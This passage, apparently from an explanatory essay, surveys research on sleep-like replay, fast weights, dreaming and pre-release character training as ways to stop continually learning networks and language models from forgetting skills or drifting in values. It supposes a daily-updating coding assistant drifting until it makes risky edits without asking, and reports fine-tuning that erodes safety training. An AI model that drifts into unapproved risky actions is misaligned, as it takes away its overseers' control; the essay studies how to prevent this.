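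It provides little evidence about the evaluation link, because the network had no preferences. A neuron's response to a pattern that isn't there is more like a false perception than a changed value. If some features did represent preferences, noise would shrink only the ones it activated, which, like clipping, could change how an agent ranks its options.

### Replay that recovers old skills

A network that learns tasks one after another often forgets the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a language model could lose its safety training in the same way.

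Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, introduced a method called Sleep Replay Consolidation. After ordinary training on each new task, it works as follows:

1. Make every unit either fire or stay silent, and rescale the weights so that enough units fire.
2. Feed the network random dots instead of images. Each pixel lights up more often if it was brighter, on average, in past training.
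3. Strengthen a connection when the units at both ends fire in turn. Weaken it when the receiving unit fires but the sending unit does not.
4. Return the units to normal and continue with testing or training.

The method needs only the average brightness of each pixel, not stored images. The researchers tested it on sets of ten categories, which a network learned two at a time. The table shows the network's final accuracy on all ten.

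| Training | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| One pair after another | 19% | 19% |
| With sleep after each pair | 48% | 45% |
| With 0.75% of the old examples mixed in | 80% | 39% |
| With both | 86% | 58% |
| All ten categories at once | 98% | 72% |

Sleep recovered much of what the network seemed to have forgotten, so the old knowledge must still have been in its weights. However, keeping a few real examples worked far better than sleep on digits, and combining the two worked best on both datasets.

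A smaller experiment shows how sleep can restore a ranking. Tadros and colleagues taught a network to label two simple images, then two more that shared many pixels with the first pair. The network then mislabelled the first pair because it scored the newer labels higher. Sleep put the correct labels back on top by lowering the scores for the wrong ones while leaving the scores for the correct ones unchanged. Shrinking every weight by the same factor could not have restored the correct ranking.

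Sleep might restore an agent's old preferences in the same way, even if nobody had kept examples of them. But the method cannot distinguish a preference that drifted from one that developers deliberately changed. Like a reset, replay that favours older learning might bring back habits that developers had corrected.

Recovering old learning can also weaken new learning. A network trained on photographs of two groups of bird species, one after the other, scored 5% on the first group and 95% on the second. With sleep, it scored 63% and 45%.

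### Replay that preserves what an agent seeks

In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing values by measuring what an agent tried to get. A network of 842 spiking neurons controlled the agent, which searched a grid for food that came in four patterns. In one task, the researchers rewarded the agent for eating horizontal pairs of dots and punished it for eating one kind of diagonal pair. In the other, they rewarded vertical pairs and punished the opposite diagonal.

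The table shows how much of the food the agent ate was the rewarded kind. An agent that chose at random would score 50%.

| Training | Horizontal task | Vertical task |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal only | 70% | 53% |
| Horizontal, then vertical | 52% | 69% |
| Horizontal, then vertical alternating with sleep | 70% | 68% |

During sleep, the researchers cut off the agent's sight and movement, stimulated the middle layer of its network with noise, and let connections change according to which neurons fired together. Each sleep lasted as long as 100 moves and followed 100 moves of training on the vertical task. The agent never practised the horizontal task again, but it kept seeking horizontal food.

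Sleep could only protect what the agent had already learned. When Golden and colleagues stimulated an untrained network with noise based on the firing rates of a network trained on the vertical task, it learned nothing about vertical food. Sleep also failed to recover the old task if it came after a long, uninterrupted period of new training. An assistant that consolidated once a month might therefore lose a preference that nightly consolidation would have saved.

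The researchers also tried protecting the old task by freezing its strongest connections. Freezing 1% of them didn't preserve the old task, and freezing 10% preserved it but stopped the agent from learning the new one. Sleep instead moved many of the old task's connections to an intermediate strength, which left room for both tasks.

In this experiment, the agent lost its preference for horizontal food without any unchecked weight growth. Whenever one connection to an output neuron changed, the simulation rescaled the neuron's other incoming connections to keep their total strength at a target level. Sleep probably helped by changing which connections were strong, since their total strength was already under control.

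The agent's loss of interest in horizontal food resembles value drift, because it was a side effect of training the agent to seek something else. But each test offered only the two patterns from one task, so the researchers never tested whether the agent preferred horizontal food to vertical. The agent may also have forgotten how to recognise and approach horizontal food, which would be a lost skill rather than a changed value.

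### Two kinds of sleep for language models

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea of sleep to language models, and both are mainly about memory. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, start from the problem that a model's store of recent text, its cache, takes up more memory as the text gets longer. They use models that also have "fast weights", a grid of numbers S that changes as the model reads. A simple version of the update is

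S_new = αS + βvkᵀ,

where v is a piece of information, k is the key for finding it again, and α and β are between 0 and 1. Because α is less than 1, it works like weight decay. If α were always 0.9 and each addition had a norm of at most 1, the norm of S could never exceed 10.

Sleep happens whenever the cache is full:

1. The model goes over the text in its cache several times and updates its fast weights on each pass.
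2. It clears the cache.
3. It reads the next part of the text.
4. When a question comes, it answers in a single pass, using its fast weights in place of the text it has cleared.

The researchers trained the models on this whole process, so the models learned to make updates that would help them answer later. More passes helped most on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. On arithmetic word problems with six operations, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 42% with one pass and 62% with four.

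This kind of sleep would neither protect the daily assistant's values nor endanger them much. The fast weights start at zero for each new text, and sleep doesn't change the model's trained weights, so weight growth can't accumulate across sessions.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, do make lasting changes. Their model stores knowledge in a series of blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. When a fast block is due for an update that might overwrite what it knows, the model first copies that knowledge to a slower block:

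1. It calculates the fast block's update without applying it.
2. It sets up a "student", a version of itself with the update applied and a small set of new weights added to the slower block. The model as it was before the update acts as the "teacher".
3. It trains only the new weights, until the student's word probabilities match the teacher's and the student completes the teacher's passages in much the same way.
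4. It applies the update, activates the new weights, and erases any additions that earlier sleeps made to the fast block.

The model then "dreams" by training on text it has written itself. It writes several passages about what it recently learned, drawing at random on unrelated knowledge to make them more varied. It keeps the passages that seem likely to teach it the most, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model learns to write more passages like the one that helped.

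Dreaming greatly improved how well the model learned new facts. After studying a passage, the full system answered 48.9% of questions about it correctly without seeing it again, compared with 35.7% without dreaming and 31.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a model learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. With three stages of consolidation, it did almost as well as when it learned each separately.

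Behrouz and colleagues' main experiments measured knowledge, reasoning and translation, so they don't show what offline consolidation does to a model's values. The paper describes synaptic downscaling as one of the main functions of sleep, but its method adds new weights instead of shrinking existing ones. If a model's weights have a norm of 10 and a sleep phase adds new ones with a norm of 1, the total norm rises to √101, or about 10.05, even though no existing weight has grown.

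Such additions could in principle outweigh a frozen preference, as in the earlier example where only the speed weight grew. The student-teacher step works against this by comparing the model's behavior before and after. This comparison is a more relevant check on whether values stay in place than the size of the weights.

### What replay would preserve

The best evidence that replay can protect values comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which trained finished assistants on 60,000 examples of educational material about chemistry. The share of harmful requests that got past the models' safety training rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the models scored worse on two tests of value alignment. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the models' original training brought that share back to about 2% and restored most of the lost alignment.

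Forgetting explains this result better than weight growth does. The models trained on 63,000 examples probably had weights about as large as those trained on 60,000, but only the models trained on the smaller set had their safety training badly weakened. However, the experiment covered only one round of further training, and the replayed examples came from developers rather than from the models.

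An agent that chooses its own material might leave out the cases that matter. Suppose one in 1,000 of the daily assistant's sessions involves a risky edit, and it replays 500 random sessions each night. The chance that none of them involves one is 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). On those nights, replay would not directly protect the assistant's habit of asking first. The developer could fix this by adding a few risky edits to every night's material.

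The choice of teacher also matters. In Behrouz and colleagues' system, the teacher is the model as it was just before the update, so if that model has already drifted, the student learns to copy the drift. Small changes could therefore add up over a year, as they can when ProRL replaces its reference model.

Dreaming could make drift worse if the test that selects the dreams favours drifted behaviour. For example, if half of the assistant's dreams show it asking before a risky edit and half show it editing straight away, a test that rewards finishing tasks quickly might let the second kind survive twice as often. If each night's dreams then reflect the ones that survived the night before, the share that involve asking will fall to 33%, then 20%, then 11%. The Price equation describes this kind of selection, which would happen even if the assistant's weights stayed the same size.

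This concern appears realistic, since Shao and colleagues' self-trained models became less safe without any harmful examples. It seems safest to let an agent write practice material about programming libraries but have developers choose the material about values.

### Character training before each release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a more direct way to keep a model's values in place: a short round of character training before each daily release. The post imagines a process similar to the one Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer. Composer shows that developers can retrain and release a model several times a day, but its published process has no character training, so it doesn't show that the training would work.

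The extra step would fit between adjusting the weights and testing the new version. It would have to be short, because repeating all of a model's alignment training every night would be very expensive.

A short round could still be enough, because it only has to correct one day's drift at a time. Suppose the assistant should ask before 90% of risky edits, and each day's training lowers that figure by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that character training closes a fraction f of whatever gap has opened up. The gap then settles at

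2(1 − f)/f

percentage points. If f is one quarter, the gap settles at 6 points, so the assistant asks before 84% of risky edits. Without character training, it would fall to 30% in a month. As with weight decay, a small correction that grows with the size of the problem can hold a steady push in check.

This balance would also hold fairly well if the assistant became rigid. If weight growth halved the effect of both the daily drift and the character training, the gap would settle at 7 points instead of 6. Rigidity is a bigger problem for a single late correction.

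Unlike a reset, character training lets the assistant keep what it has learned about programming, and developers can change the training material when they want to change the assistant's values. But the training can only reinforce what the material covers. The assistant might also learn to behave well on questions that look like character training while its behavior in ordinary coding sessions keeps drifting, so developers would also need to test it on realistic tasks.

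Character training also doesn't limit the size of the weights. If it added 100 training steps to the assistant's usual 1,000 each night, normalized weights that grow as the square root of the number of steps would end up about 5% larger than without it. A developer worried about weight growth would still need weight decay or projection.

The timing works for Composer because its weights change only between releases, so users would always get a version that had just been through character training. An agent that updated its weights during a conversation could drift before its next character training session.

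### Do AI systems need sleep?

The writer Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that animals sleep and play because of biological limits that AI systems don't share. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its head. A robot cat could start with the weights of an experienced one and would need only a few seconds or minutes to adjust to its new body.

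Gwern applies the same reasoning to three possible functions of sleep. If dreaming makes an animal's model of the world more reliable, an AI developer can do the equivalent training on separate computers while the robots keep working. If sleep helps animals practise movements, a developer can train those movements once and copy them to every robot. If sleep stops synapses from growing too strong, as Tononi and Cirelli propose, a developer can add regularization or normalization to the network, assuming its weights would otherwise grow too large.

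The argument about downtime is convincing. Composer's developers already train the next version while people use the current one. Weight decay and projection can also run during ordinary training, so an artificial network doesn't need a separate phase to control its weights.

It is less convincing as evidence that the underlying problems are already solved. Activation normalization doesn't stop weights from growing, and the agent that forgot about horizontal food still needed replay despite having a form of weight control.

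Copying an agent's weights spreads its values along with its skills. If every robot cat starts with the weights of the same experienced one, they will all inherit any drift it had already undergone.

But developers, unlike evolution, can keep an unchanged copy of the agent from the day of its release. Each night, the daily assistant's developer could ask this copy what it would do about a set of risky edits and train the current version to give the same answers. Because the copy stays fixed, its answers would not drift along with the current version's. The developer would have to leave out any answers that programmers had since corrected.
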